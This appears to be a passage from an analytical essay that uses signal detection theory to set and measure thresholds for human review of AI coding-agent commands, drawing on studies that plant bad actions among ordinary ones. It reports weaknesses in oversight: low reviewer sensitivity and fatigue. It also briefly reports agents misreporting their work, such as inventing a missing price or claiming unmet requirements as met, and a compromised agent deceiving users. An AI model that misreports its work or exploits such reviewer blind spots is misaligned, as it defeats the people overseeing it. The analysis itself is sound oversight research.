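Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, note that the effects of rarity and stakes on the best criterion add together. When 1 command in 1,000 is bad, rarity contributes +6.9 to ln β* and the stakes contribute −7.6, so they nearly cancel, leaving −0.7. Anyone who considers only one of them will set the criterion far from its best value.

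A reviewer who tries to make as many correct decisions as possible treats a miss and a false rejection as equally bad, so their β is 999. With d′ = 2, they would catch 0.7% of the bad commands and save seven cents per command before the cost of review, compared with $7.83 at the best criterion. Lynn and Barrett (2014), in *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory*, found a smaller loss from maximizing accuracy in a simulation where false alarms carried a larger penalty than misses. The most accurate criterion earned 7.1 points, while the best criterion earned 7.5 with slightly lower accuracy.

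Ignoring rarity is the opposite mistake. *Better Decisions through Science* (2000), a magazine article by the same three authors, explains that cracks in aircraft wings are so rare that reporting them on slight evidence would ground an unworkable number of sound planes. The stakes alone would seem to justify such reports, since a missed crack risks lives and a false alarm only loses money.

The table gives the best criterion for a reviewer with d′ = 2 when B = $5 and k = $0.10. V is the saving per command compared with running everything, and the last column compares review with the better of two alternatives, running everything or blocking everything.

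| Base rate | L | β* | c* | H | F | V | Saving over the better fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $10,000 | 50 | 1.96 | 17.0% | 0.2% | −$0.09 | −$0.09 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10,000 | 5.0 | 0.80 | 57.7% | 3.6% | $0.30 | $0.30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | 0.50 | −0.35 | 91.1% | 25.7% | $7.73 | $2.72 |
| 1 in 100 | $10,000 | 0.05 | −1.50 | 99.4% | 69.2% | $95.86 | $0.81 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1,000 | 5.0 | 0.80 | 57.8% | 3.6% | $0.30 | $0.30 |
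| 1 in 1,000 | $100,000 | 0.05 | −1.50 | 99.4% | 69.1% | $95.83 | $0.82 |

The last two rows nearly repeat the second and fourth, because a tenfold change in the stakes has almost the same effect as a tenfold change in the base rate. They also show why one criterion can't suit every command. A developer might review a change to a test database and a change to the production database within the same hour. If the losses are $1,000 and $100,000 and the base rates are equal, the developer should reject about 4% of good commands for the test database and 69% for the production database. *Removable Defects* (2026) concludes that the threshold is an economic quantity, and that a system is badly built if nobody can adjust its threshold when the stakes change. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) makes the same point about software that reads financial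 documents, where errors in different fields have different consequences.

Swets and colleagues report that manufacturers chose the original thresholds of HIV blood tests for screening donated blood, and that the thresholds stayed the same when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people, even though the consequences of a false positive had changed. It had meant throwing away a pint of good blood, but now it meant alarming a healthy person and sending them for more tests. The populations differed even more, with the virus present in about 30 in 100,000 low-risk blood donors, compared with 45,000 in 100,000 visitors to methadone clinics. If the consequences of each outcome had stayed the same, the best slope would still have ranged from about 3,000 for the donors to nearly 1 for the clinic visitors.

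One of the three tests examined had a slope of 0.40. For this setting to be the best one, the formula implies that a missed infection would have to be about 8,300 times as bad as a false positive among the low-risk donors, but only three times as bad at the methadone clinics. It is hard to think of values that would justify both ratios.

The formula doesn't need exact inputs, because V changes slowly near its maximum. For a reviewer with d′ = 2 and 1 bad command in 1,000, setting β at twice or half its best value loses about 20 cents of the $7.83, and setting it ten times too high loses $2.23. So a team that knows its base rate and losses only to within a factor of two can still place the criterion well.

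Some kinds of agent output are bad far more often than the commands in the standing example. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) reports on 6,973 patches to Django, a web framework, that had passed their tests. One in six (1,162) were wrong according to SWE-ABS, a published set of verdicts. The odds that such a patch is good are 5 to 1, so the neutral criterion, c = 0, is best if accepting a wrong patch is five times as bad as rejecting a good one. If it were 2,000 times as bad, as in the standing example, the best criterion for a reviewer with d′ = 2 would reject about 98% of the good patches, which is nearly the same as rejecting every patch.

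### What low sensitivity does to the best policy

The best criterion, c*, is ln β* divided by d′. Sensitivity does not affect β*, so a reviewer with half the sensitivity needs a criterion twice as far from neutral. Lynn and Barrett compare this with crossing a cluttered room in the dark. There are no more obstacles than in the light, and stepping on one hurts no more, but people walk more cautiously because they can't tell an obstacle from clear floor. In their example β* is 4, and the best criterion moves from 0.7 to about 1.2 when d′ falls from 2.0 to 1.1.

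The next table shows this effect in the standing example, with savings after the ten-cent review cost.

| d′ | Base rate | c* | H | F | Saving over the better fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 10,000 | 3.22 | 0.15% | 0.03% | −$0.10 |
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.61 | 13.4% | 1.7% | −$0.05 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.80 | 57.7% | 3.6% | $0.30 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.54 | 83.2% | 2.1% | $0.63 |
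| 0.5 | 1 in 1,000 | −1.39 | 94.9% | 87.2% | $0.03 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | −0.69 | 88.4% | 57.7% | $0.85 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 | −0.35 | 91.1% | 25.7% | $2.72 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | −0.23 | 95.8% | 10.2% | $3.97 |

Weak evidence rarely justifies departing from the better fixed rule. If 1 in 10,000 actions is harmful, running everything is better than a ban, so the least sensitive reviewer should approve practically everything. At 1 in 1,000, a ban is better, and the same reviewer should reject practically everything.

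A low hit rate therefore doesn't prove that a reviewer is careless. Using the best criterion, the reviewer with d′ = 1 catches 13.4% of bad commands at the first base rate. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a criterion that produced the same hit rate would be a serious error.

Few developers would tolerate the best policy for d′ = 1 at 1 bad command in 1,000. Of 10,000 commands, the reviewer would reject about 5,760 good ones and stop 8.8 of the 10 bad ones, or roughly 650 good commands rejected for each bad one stopped. The policy is worthwhile at the standing example's prices: the false rejections cost $28,800 and the reviews cost $1,000, while the bad commands stopped would have cost $88,400. But an agent is not much use if the reviewer rejects more than half of its commands, and the developer would probably turn the prompts off or stop using the agent for such work.

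The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) once ordered airlines to shut down collision-warning devices because the alarms were distracting pilots and air traffic controllers, according to Swets and colleagues. Officials have also asked whether pilots will keep responding quickly if only one alarm in 20 is true. By comparison, at this base rate even the reviewer with d′ = 3 is right in only about one of every 108 rejections.

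However, a policy isn't necessarily wrong because it makes many false rejections per catch. The FAA once considered a luggage scanner that would detect 95% of plastic explosives and wrongly flag 5% of harmless bags. One estimate was that it would raise 5 million false alarms for every true one, which implies about one bomb in 95 million bags. In the normal model, the scanner's setting has a β of 1, so at that bomb rate it is the best setting if a missed bomb is 95 million times as bad as a false alarm. This would be the case if, for example, a second look at a bag cost $10 and a destroyed airliner cost $950 million.

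If the d′ = 1 policy seems intolerable, one possible reason is that $5 is too low a price for a false rejection, especially when there are thousands of them. Suppose the true figure is $20. The best policy for d′ = 1 then rejects 12% of good commands instead of 58%, and the hit rate falls from 88% to 42%. For d′ = 3, the same correction lowers the false rejection rate only from 10% to 4% and the hit rate from 96% to 90%. An insensitive reviewer's best policy therefore depends much more than a sensitive reviewer's on prices that nobody knows well.

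At the original prices, raising d′ from 1 to 3 is worth $3.12 per command, or about $31,000 over 10,000 commands. A reviewer with a d′ of 1 cannot make up that difference by changing the criterion.

*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) tested whether weak AI models can review patches written by stronger coding agents. On 121 held-out patches, a review process that could run its own checks caught 76% of the bad ones but also rejected 66% of the good ones. These rates resemble those of the intolerable policy and correspond to a d′ of only about 0.3, though the sample was small and the reviewer could also abstain. The paper recommends using part of the review budget for targeted checks and sending the reviewer only the cases those checks don't resolve. In signal detection terms, this is an attempt to raise d′ by giving the reviewer better evidence.

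An automated guard can reach the same extreme. *Oversight Has a Capacity* tested one that either lets a coding agent's action run or stops it for a person to judge. On a set of 125 deliberately difficult actions, the policy with the lowest total penalty was to stop almost everything. This is because two thirds of the actions were dangerous and the average penalty for a miss was about 21 times that for a false alarm, which made β* about 0.024. The guard should have let an action run only if its score was more than 40 times as probable for a safe action as for a dangerous one, and the scores were rarely that informative. The author chose the highest penalty, 50 to 1, and acknowledges that it drives the result. The base rate matters just as much. With the same penalties and 1 dangerous action in 1,000, β* would be about 47, and the guard should let almost everything run.

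### A free check at a very low base rate

In theory, a free check never does harm if the reviewer uses the best criterion. The reviewer could always approve everything or reject everything, so the best criterion can't do worse than either. In the normal model, a free check always has a value above zero, because the likelihood ratio e^(d′x) has no upper limit. However rare bad commands are, some impressions are suspicious enough to justify a rejection.

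The expected value of an approval step can be extremely small. If 1 command in 100,000 is bad, β* is 50, and a reviewer with d′ = 1 should set c at 3.9. The reviewer would then catch one bad command in 3,100 and reject one good command in 195,000. Over about 310 million commands, the reviewer would make one catch, saving $10,000, and wrongly reject about 1,590 good commands, costing $7,940. The net gain is about $2,060, or 0.0007 cents per command.

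Reviewing a million commands at ten cents each would cost $100,000 and save less than $7. Even a review that takes a tenth of a second of a developer's time costs far more than it saves. Before subtracting the cost of review, a better reviewer is worth about 0.9 cents per command at d′ = 2 and 4.5 cents at d′ = 3, still less than the ten cents each review costs. Even a perfect reviewer would only break even at this base rate.

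The guarantee also depends on the reviewer using the right criterion. If the reviewer with d′ = 1 uses the neutral criterion at this base rate, they will reject 31% of good commands, and the free check will lose $1.47 per command, which is more than 200,000 times the most it could gain.

Even the tiny gain depends on the far tails of two normal curves, where nobody has data. If nothing on the screen is ever more than 20 times as probable for a bad command as for a good one, no impression reaches a β* of 50. The reviewer should then approve every command, and the check adds no value.

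### Fixing an error rate instead of a price

Many people refuse to say how many false rejections are as bad as one miss. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed a rule that works without this number. It limits the rate of one type of error and then minimises the rate of the other. TU Berlin's *Neyman-Pearson and the ROC* gives radar as an example, because radar operators rarely know how probable a target is. The rule requires only a limit on false alarms, not a base rate or costs. *Performance measures for Neyman-Pearson classification* (2005) presents it as an alternative to minimising expected cost, and suggests that it is more natural for classifying disease or detecting network intrusions.

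For an approval step, a team could cap the false rejection rate F at 3%. The best rule under the cap is again a cut-off on the likelihood ratio, placed where F reaches 3%. In the normal model, this puts the criterion at c = −d′/2 − z(0.03). For a reviewer with d′ = 2, c is 0.88 and the hit rate is 55%. A team that worries more about misses could instead cap the miss rate at 5%. The same reviewer would then need a criterion of −0.64 and would reject 36% of good commands.

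Both caps are easy to state and don't involve p. The table gives V for each policy in the standing example, with d′ = 2.

| Base rate | Best criterion | False rejections capped at 3% | Misses capped at 5% | Block everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $0.30 | $0.30 | −$0.96 | −$4.00 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $7.73 | $5.22 | $7.60 | $5.00 |
| 1 in 100 | $95.86 | $54.50 | $93.11 | $95.05 |

The 3% cap is almost perfect when 1 in 10,000 commands is bad. At 1 in 100, it gives up more than $40 per command, and a ban would be far better. The cap on misses does well at 1 in 1,000 but is worse than no review at 1 in 10,000. Neither cap depends on how common bad commands are, so the team can't tell from the cap itself when it is performing badly.

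The rule also implies a weighting of the two errors. TU Berlin's *The Bayes Decision Rule* compares the two approaches, which both lead to a likelihood-ratio test but choose its threshold differently. Every threshold on the curve is therefore the best one for some ratio of the harm of a miss to the harm of a false rejection. With d′ = 2, the 3% cap gives a β of 5.8, which is optimal at 1 bad command in 10,000 if a miss is about 1,700 times as bad as a false rejection. At 1 in 1,000 the implied ratio is 170, and at 1 in 100 it is 17. A team that keeps its cap while its agent gets worse is treating bad commands as less harmful than before, without having decided that they are.

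A target can also be unreachable. The guard in *Oversight Has a Capacity* could catch every dangerous action only by stopping about 100% of the safe ones. *READY or Not* sets reliability targets for business agents. When human review succeeded only 80% of the time, no policy that left the agent any work achieved a reliability above 0.775. Swets and colleagues report that buyers of cockpit warning systems have even specified a high hit rate without mentioning false alarms, and that manufacturers have been willing to comply.

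The rule suits a team that has a real limit on rejections, either because its staff can handle only 50 rejected commands a day or because it knows that its developers will turn off the prompts if refusals exceed some rate. The rule is also reasonable when nobody can estimate the base rate even roughly, as with a new agent or an attacker who chooses when to attack.

Reluctance to state the costs of errors is a weaker reason. Swets and colleagues point out that no court has ever said how many safe people it would confine to prevent the release of one violent patient, although every decision to confine someone implies an answer. They argue that stating the costs openly invites criticism that can improve the decision. They also cite a survey that asked medical directors at AIDS testing centres how probable infection had to be before they would discuss a shorter life expectancy with a patient.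 A quarter would do so above 15%, while half wanted at least 95%. Those two thresholds imply cost ratios that differ by a factor of more than 100.

A team that prefers to cap false rejections can still work out how many of them it is treating as equal to one miss. That number is the odds that a command is good, estimated from a rough base rate, divided by the reviewer's β at the cap. If the result is 17 and the commands can delete a production database, the cap is too low.

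## How well people detect bad agent actions

To choose a criterion or judge a cap on false rejections, a team needs to know its reviewers' hit rate, H, and false rejection rate, F. Most teams have only a log of approvals and rejections, which gives the overall rejection rate, pH + (1 − p)F, where p is the share of commands that are bad. When bad commands are rare, this rate barely depends on H, so the log is little use for estimating H. When they are more common, the log doesn't determine F either. If developers reject 3% of commands and 1 in 50 is bad, F could be anywhere from 1.0%, if they catch every bad command, to 3.1%, if they catch none.

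Measuring H requires a set of actions known to be bad. A team could label its log afterwards, but if 1 command in 1,000 is bad, it would have to label about 100,000 commands to find 100 bad ones. Planting bad commands takes much less work.

### Tests with planted actions

In a planted test, a bad action is placed among the ordinary ones a reviewer sees, and the system blocks it whatever the reviewer answers. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes occasionally testing reviewers at banks this way, using actions that are wrong but harmless. It also proposes classifying an agent by how its reviewers behave instead of by its settings. If the logs show that reviewers approve by reflex, the agent no longer counts as having its important actions approved by a person, even if the software sends every one to a person for approval.

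A test's estimate of how well people detect bad actions depends on its good actions as much as its bad ones. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, recommends pairing planted faults with matched controls that have no fault. Suppose that every planted command deletes something and that developers catch 40% of them. They might reject 3% of all good commands but 15% of good deletions, because deletions look risky. Their d′ is 1.6 when calculated with the 3% rate and 0.8 with the 15% rate. Only the 0.8 measures how well they tell a bad deletion from a good one.

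A reviewer can also reject a bad action for the wrong reason. In their experiment with AI reviewers, Chen and colleagues therefore recorded whether each correct rejection named the requirement the recommendation had broken. A team could do the same by asking reviewers for a one-line reason with each rejection.

The usual correction for rates of 0% or 100% has the most effect in small tests. It gives a reviewer who catches 10 of 10 planted bad commands a detection rate of 95.5%, and one who catches 100 of 100 a rate of 99.5%. If both reject 3% of good commands, their d′ values are 3.6 and 4.5, a difference due entirely to the number of planted commands. A team whose reviewers catch every planted command would learn more from planting ones that are harder to detect.

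Ordinary traffic includes plenty of good commands, so the number of planted bad commands usually limits precision. The table assumes that reviewers catch half the planted commands and that F is 3%. The last column shows, for the running example, where a ban would become better than review.

| Plants | 95% interval for H | Implied d′ | Upper end of the review range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30% to 70% | 1.4 to 2.4 | 1 in 1,480 to 1 in 630 |
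| 100 | 40% to 60% | 1.6 to 2.1 | 1 in 1,260 to 1 in 850 |
| 400 | 45% to 55% | 1.8 to 2.0 | 1 in 1,160 to 1 in 950 |

About 100 planted bad commands is a sensible minimum for estimating a single hit rate. Comparing two versions of a prompt takes roughly 170 plants per version for an 80% chance of distinguishing a hit rate of 45% from one of 60%. If 1 prompt in 100 were a plant, ten developers who each see 100 prompts a day could get through 100 plants in ten days. But plants would then be ten times as common as real bad commands are in the running example, and the extra bad commands could make reviewers more suspicious.

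### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

Anthropic published the largest test of this kind on coding agents in August 2026. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, whether or not the tester approved the command.

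Of the 1,053 testers, 143 rejected the command, a hit rate of 13.6% (95% interval about 11.6% to 15.8%). Testers who saw the command early in a session rejected it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

The average is precise, but it can describe very different groups of people. Every tester may have had about a one-in-seven chance of noticing the command, or one tester in seven may have read every prompt while the rest read none. Because each tester saw only one planted command, the results can't distinguish these cases. A clearer prompt might help everyone in the first case, but it would do nothing for people who never read prompts.

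The study gives no false rejection rate. The weak reviewer in the earlier examples therefore combines the testers' hit rate with the 3% rejection rate of Claude Code's users. Since z(0.136) = −1.10 and z(0.03) = −1.88, the combination gives

d′ = −1.10 + 1.88 = 0.78

c = −(−1.10 − 1.88)/2 = 1.49

These values depend heavily on the borrowed rate. If the testers rejected 1% of good commands, d′ would be 1.2, and if they rejected 10%, it would be 0.2. The 3% also comes from different people doing different work. Half of active users of the command-line version have written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, so the rate covers only the prompts that remain. Most of those prompts are probably for routine commands. People may well reject good commands more often when they look dangerous, in which case the d′ of 0.78 is too high.

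Without the false-rejection rate, the fall from 17% to 5% is also ambiguous. If the testers rejected 3% of good commands throughout, their d′ fell from 0.9 to 0.2, and they had almost stopped distinguishing good commands from bad ones. If d′ stayed at 0.78, they had become more lenient, and their false rejections would have fallen from about 4% to 0.8%. Anthropic also doesn't report how many testers were in each group, or whether it randomized when each tester saw the command. Tiredness is an obvious explanation, but the data don't show whether it affected sensitivity or the criterion.

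Anthropic was making the case for its own product, an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands, so an independent replication would be valuable. The 13.6% could be too low or too high for developers at work. The testers had no project of their own to protect, which probably made them less careful. But they knew they were being evaluated, and the planted command was clearly dangerous. Developers at work also see commands like the branch deletion, where nothing on the screen looks wrong.

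### A test that measured both rates

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured H and F in the same people. They had 80 unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, each approve or deny 12 actions proposed by an agent, half of them bad. Many of the bad actions looked harmless on their own. In one example, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both allowed, and only the file's history shows that the action breaks the instruction.

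Each volunteer used one of four prompts. The basic prompt gave a short description of the action, and the second added the exact details of the call. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but combined the relevant steps into one statement of what the action would do, with links to the supporting events. The estimates of d′ and c below are calculated from the published counts.

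| Prompt | H | F | d′ | c | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 | 16.3 s |
| Exact details added | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 | 23.4 s |
| Instruction and full log added | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, consequence stated | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 | 33.2 s |

The hit rate rose by 31 points from the first prompt to the last, partly because the volunteers got better at telling bad actions from good ones and partly because they became more willing to reject any action. If people with the basic prompt had only lowered their criterion until they rejected 14.2% of good actions, they would have caught about 57% of the bad ones. So roughly 12 of the 31 points came from the lower criterion and 19 from higher sensitivity.

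With 20 people per prompt, even this split is uncertain. A rough 95% interval for the whole rise in d′ just includes zero, and it would be wider if it accounted for each person making 12 decisions. The evidence for the last step alone is weaker. Hossain and colleagues estimate that stating the consequence cut approvals of bad actions by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

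If the measured rates held in the standing example, whether review was worth having could depend on the prompt. At $60 an hour, the median decision costs 27 cents with the basic prompt and 55 cents with the last one. At 1 bad command in 1,000, a ban saves $5.00 per command compared with running everything, while review would save $3.81 with the basic prompt and $6.32 with the last one. At 1 in 10,000, review would lose money with either prompt, and would lose more with the last one because it takes longer to read. The last prompt does better than the basic one when more than about 1 command in 5,400 is bad.

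The statements of consequence were correct in this experiment. In practice, software would have to produce them, and in a separate test the software detected 89% of violations. A developer who relied on the statement might miss many of the other 11%. The statement also did not help volunteers catch violations that depended on a link across several steps. They approved 7 of 30 such actions with the plain log and 7 of 30 with the statement.

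### Checking finished work

People often judge an agent's work only once it is done, when they have more to look at than a line in a prompt and usually more time. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people who knew Python complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a silent defect in the other two. Participants were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. In one task, which was to add up a member's charges, the defective code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

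Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%) and recognised at least 30 (42%). The recognition rate is more relevant to an approval step than the repair rate. Results varied widely between tasks. Nine of 12 people fixed the refund defect, while only one of 12 noticed that the agent had merged back-to-back classes in a timetable. An average hit rate therefore depends on which defects the experimenters planted.

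In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the compulsory checks, but often only by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. There were 43 failures.

| Where the check failed | Cases |
|---|---|
| No checking beyond the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Only general checks | 23 |
| Checked a plausible but unrelated risk | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
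| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In 34 of the 43 failures, the person never produced evidence that would have exposed the defect, so being more suspicious would have helped only if it had led them to run a different test.

Participants' confidence did not predict whether they succeeded. When they failed to fix a defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they failed, but part of the difference may be the time it takes to repair a defect after finding it. Dissanayake and colleagues don't report how often people wrongly changed correct code, so d′ can't be calculated from their results.

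In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues studied an agent that answers questions by browsing the web. In an early trial, users asked it how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. When the agent couldn't find the youth price, it often estimated one, and only three of the six users affected noticed. The researchers then designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and linked each to the relevant step or screenshot. Twelve employees of a large technology company each judged eight answers, half of which were wrong. They used the new interface for half the answers and the original for the rest.

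Accuracy was 73% with the original interface and 77% with the new one, which is not a meaningful difference. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either interface. They rejected two correct answers with the original interface and none with the new one, which accounts for the whole difference in accuracy. Those two answers raise d′ from 1.4 to 2.2 after the usual correction, so a test this small measures sensitivity poorly.

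The new interface seemed to save time, with people taking an average of 230 seconds instead of 271 to correctly identify a wrong answer. But when people missed an error, they were more confident with the new interface, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. A faster check with the same hit rate is useful because it lowers k, but the extra confidence could undo some of that benefit if it led people to skip other precautions.

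*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested how well experts detect errors in an AI system's scores of teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 videos, then saw the system's scores with its reasons and marked how far they agreed with each. The researchers had changed some of the scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They told the experts to verify the scores but not that some were false. They discarded 8 of the 34 planted errors because experts disagreed about the right score or because checking it required outside knowledge.

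The experts disagreed with 44% of the remaining planted scores and with 10% of the correct ones, which gives a d′ of 1.1 and a c of 0.7. Their graded ratings give a second estimate of d′. The area under their ROC curve was 0.77, which converts to a d′ of 1.0 using the formula in *Represented but misread* (2026), d′ = √2 × z(area). The two estimates agree well, but this is only a weak test of the normal model.

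The experts caught larger errors more often: 29% of the scores that were wrong by two points, 41% of those wrong by three and 55% of those wrong by four. With false alarms at 10%, d′ rises from 0.7 for two-point errors to 1.4 for four-point errors. Sensitivity therefore depends on both the reviewer and the faults under review. Dong and colleagues also found that the experts seldom revised their own scores after seeing the AI's, whether the AI was right or wrong. Marking disagreement on a form is easier than acting on it, so a similar group might reject fewer than 44% of bad actions at a real approval prompt.

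### Comparing the results

Raw hit rates are hard to compare because people in some studies rejected much more readily than in others. The last column of the table uses the equal-spread model to estimate the hit rate each group would have if it rejected 3% of good items.

| Study | Task and evidence | H | F | d′ | H if F were 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One command, text of the prompt | 13.6% | 3% (borrowed) | 0.8 | 14% |
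| Hossain and colleagues, basic prompt | One action, short description | 45% | 8% | 1.3 | 27% |
| Hossain and colleagues, last prompt | One action, instruction, history and consequence | 76% | 14% | 1.8 | 46% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, original interface | Finished answer, full record and web access | 54% | 8% | 1.4 | 31% |
| Dong and colleagues | AI score, its reasons and the video | 44% | 10% | 1.1 | 23% |
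| Dissanayake and colleagues | Finished code, instructions and tests | 39% fixed | – | – | – |

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026), 86 Python programmers judged assertions, which are statements in code about what should be true when it runs. They correctly judged 49% of the incorrect assertions and 74% of the correct ones, which gives a d′ of 0.6. With that d′, they would catch about 10% of incorrect assertions if they rejected only 3% of correct ones.

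On this common scale, Anthropic's 13.6% looks less exceptional. Hossain's volunteers with the basic prompt caught 45%, but more than half the gap between the two groups disappears when they are compared at the same rate of rejecting good actions. Half the actions in Hossain's experiment were bad, so it made sense for the volunteers to reject readily. Developers at work see far fewer bad commands, so their criterion is probably much higher. So an experiment's hit rate shouldn't go straight into the value formula. Its d′ is a better guide, provided the actions and the evidence are similar.

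The estimates of d′ range from 0.6 to 1.8, and most are near 1. That is low for the standing example, in which 1 command in 1,000 is bad. A reviewer with a d′ of 1 would do best there by rejecting more than half of the good commands, and none of these groups came close to rejecting that many.

Participants in these studies could not lose data or money by missing a bad action. One of Dissanayake's participants said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would check more in serious work. Real stakes might raise sensitivity by making people look harder, or they might only make people more willing to reject actions.

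People who aren't looking for errors do much worse. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people realistic jobs, such as choosing a candidate from a set of résumés, with help from an agent that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed an attack. Nobody had asked them to review anything, so this is not a hit rate for an approval step. It may be closer to the hit rate of a developer who treats prompts as an interruption to the real task.

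### What raises sensitivity

The most promising remedy is to show reviewers the facts that distinguish a bad action from a good one. In Hossain's experiment, those facts were the user's instruction and the file's history. For the branch deletion, the approval prompt could show the request to "clean up old branches" next to a note that the command deletes the team's shared copies.

The source of the evidence people are shown probably matters. Hossain's prompts drew on a record of the agent's actions kept by separate software. The annotations in Grunde-McLaughlin's interface followed the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the interface marked the requirement as met. This may be why Hossain's prompts seemed to help people catch bad actions and Grunde-McLaughlin's annotations did not, although the tasks and participants also differed. In Grunde-McLaughlin's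 earlier studies, people who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. Explanations don't reliably help either. Kaufman and Murali found that plain-language explanations gave programmers no overall benefit.

When the evidence isn't on the screen, the reviewer has to produce it. A reviewer can easily expose the refund defect by entering a charge and an equal refund and seeing that the total isn't zero. An approval prompt could supply similar evidence by including a dry run that lists what a command would delete.

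Skill helps in some settings. In Dissanayake's study, beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference. But Li and colleagues found that technical experts were often more easily deceived than other people. They attribute this to experts trusting the agent's process and overlooking the content. Knowing the code probably helps only when the reviewer applies that knowledge to the action under review.

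Feedback may also help. After Dissanayake's participants saw the results of their first three tasks, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they recognised the defect in 54% of cases, up from 31%. This suggests better detection, but a change in criterion can't be ruled out without a false rejection rate, and one participant said the first results had made them suspect a trap. The effect of a visible failure seemed short-lived. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, and those 11 came from only six people.

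### Single commands and whole plans

Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but 3% of individual permission requests. Closer scrutiny of plans is only one possible reason. A plan provides some of the evidence that seems to raise sensitivity, because it sets out the agent's intentions in one place and the user can compare them with the request. But users who differ greatly in their ability to detect bad actions could have the same rejection rate.

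Users with very different sensitivity can reject the same share of plans. Suppose 40% of plans fail to do what the user wanted. Users who caught 90% of those and rejected 5% of the good plans would reject 39% overall, with a d′ of 2.9. Suppose instead that 30% of plans are unsatisfactory and that users are only as sensitive as Anthropic's testers appeared to be, with a d′ of 0.78. If they lowered their criterion to about 0.13, they would catch 60% of the unsatisfactory plans and reject 30% of the good ones, which is also 39% overall. Users could also reach 39% by rejecting plans at random.

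Users have good reasons to reject plans more readily than commands. A plan usually comes before the work, so sending it back wastes little work, and a user may reject a sound plan just to add a detail. A plan can also be bad because it is incomplete or not to the user's taste, while a bad command is one that should not run at all.

A plan can also hide an important fault. "Delete branches that have already been merged" sounds reasonable, and the user may approve it without learning that the agent will delete the shared copies. To find out whether people detect such faults better in plans or in commands, a team would have to plant the same fault in both, add matched good examples of each, and compare d′.

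## What shifts reviewers' criteria in practice

Anthropic's testers appeared to have a d′ of 0.78. In the running example, a reviewer with that d′ should set the criterion at about −0.9 when 1 command in 1,000 is bad. The testers' criterion is about 1.5 if we use the borrowed 3% rejection rate. A gap like this can arise because reviewers misjudge how common bad commands are, because errors affect them differently than they affect the organisation, or because they move the criterion too little when the base rate or the stakes change.

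### Beliefs, private costs and incomplete adjustment

Suppose a developer with d′ = 2 has approved commands for months without an accident and now believes that 1 in 10,000 is bad, when the true rate is still 1 in 1,000. The best criterion is −0.35 for the true rate and 0.80 for the rate the developer believes. Using 0.80 instead of −0.35 lowers the hit rate from 91% to 58% and costs the organisation $2.23 per command.

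Another developer knows the true base rate, but loses their own time when they block a good command, while colleagues bear most of the harm when they approve one that deletes the shared branches. If the developer feels only $1,000 of the $10,000 loss, the best criterion for them is again 0.80. The two developers would leave identical approval logs, but telling them the true base rate would change only the behaviour of the one who had it wrong.

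Private costs can also make a reviewer too strict. A security officer who would take the blame for a leak, and who never waits for the agent, might count a false rejection as costing 50 cents instead of $5. That moves the officer's criterion to −1.5, where the officer rejects 69% of good commands and costs the organisation $1.34 more per command than at the best criterion.

A reviewer can adjust too little even with the right beliefs and incentives. When the developer goes from reviewing changes to a test database, where the loss is $1,000, to reviewing changes to the production database, where it is $100,000, the criterion should fall from 0.80 to −1.50. A developer who moves it only halfway still catches 91% of the bad production commands, but this partial adjustment costs about $6 per command, and a ban would do better than the review.

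### The prevalence effect

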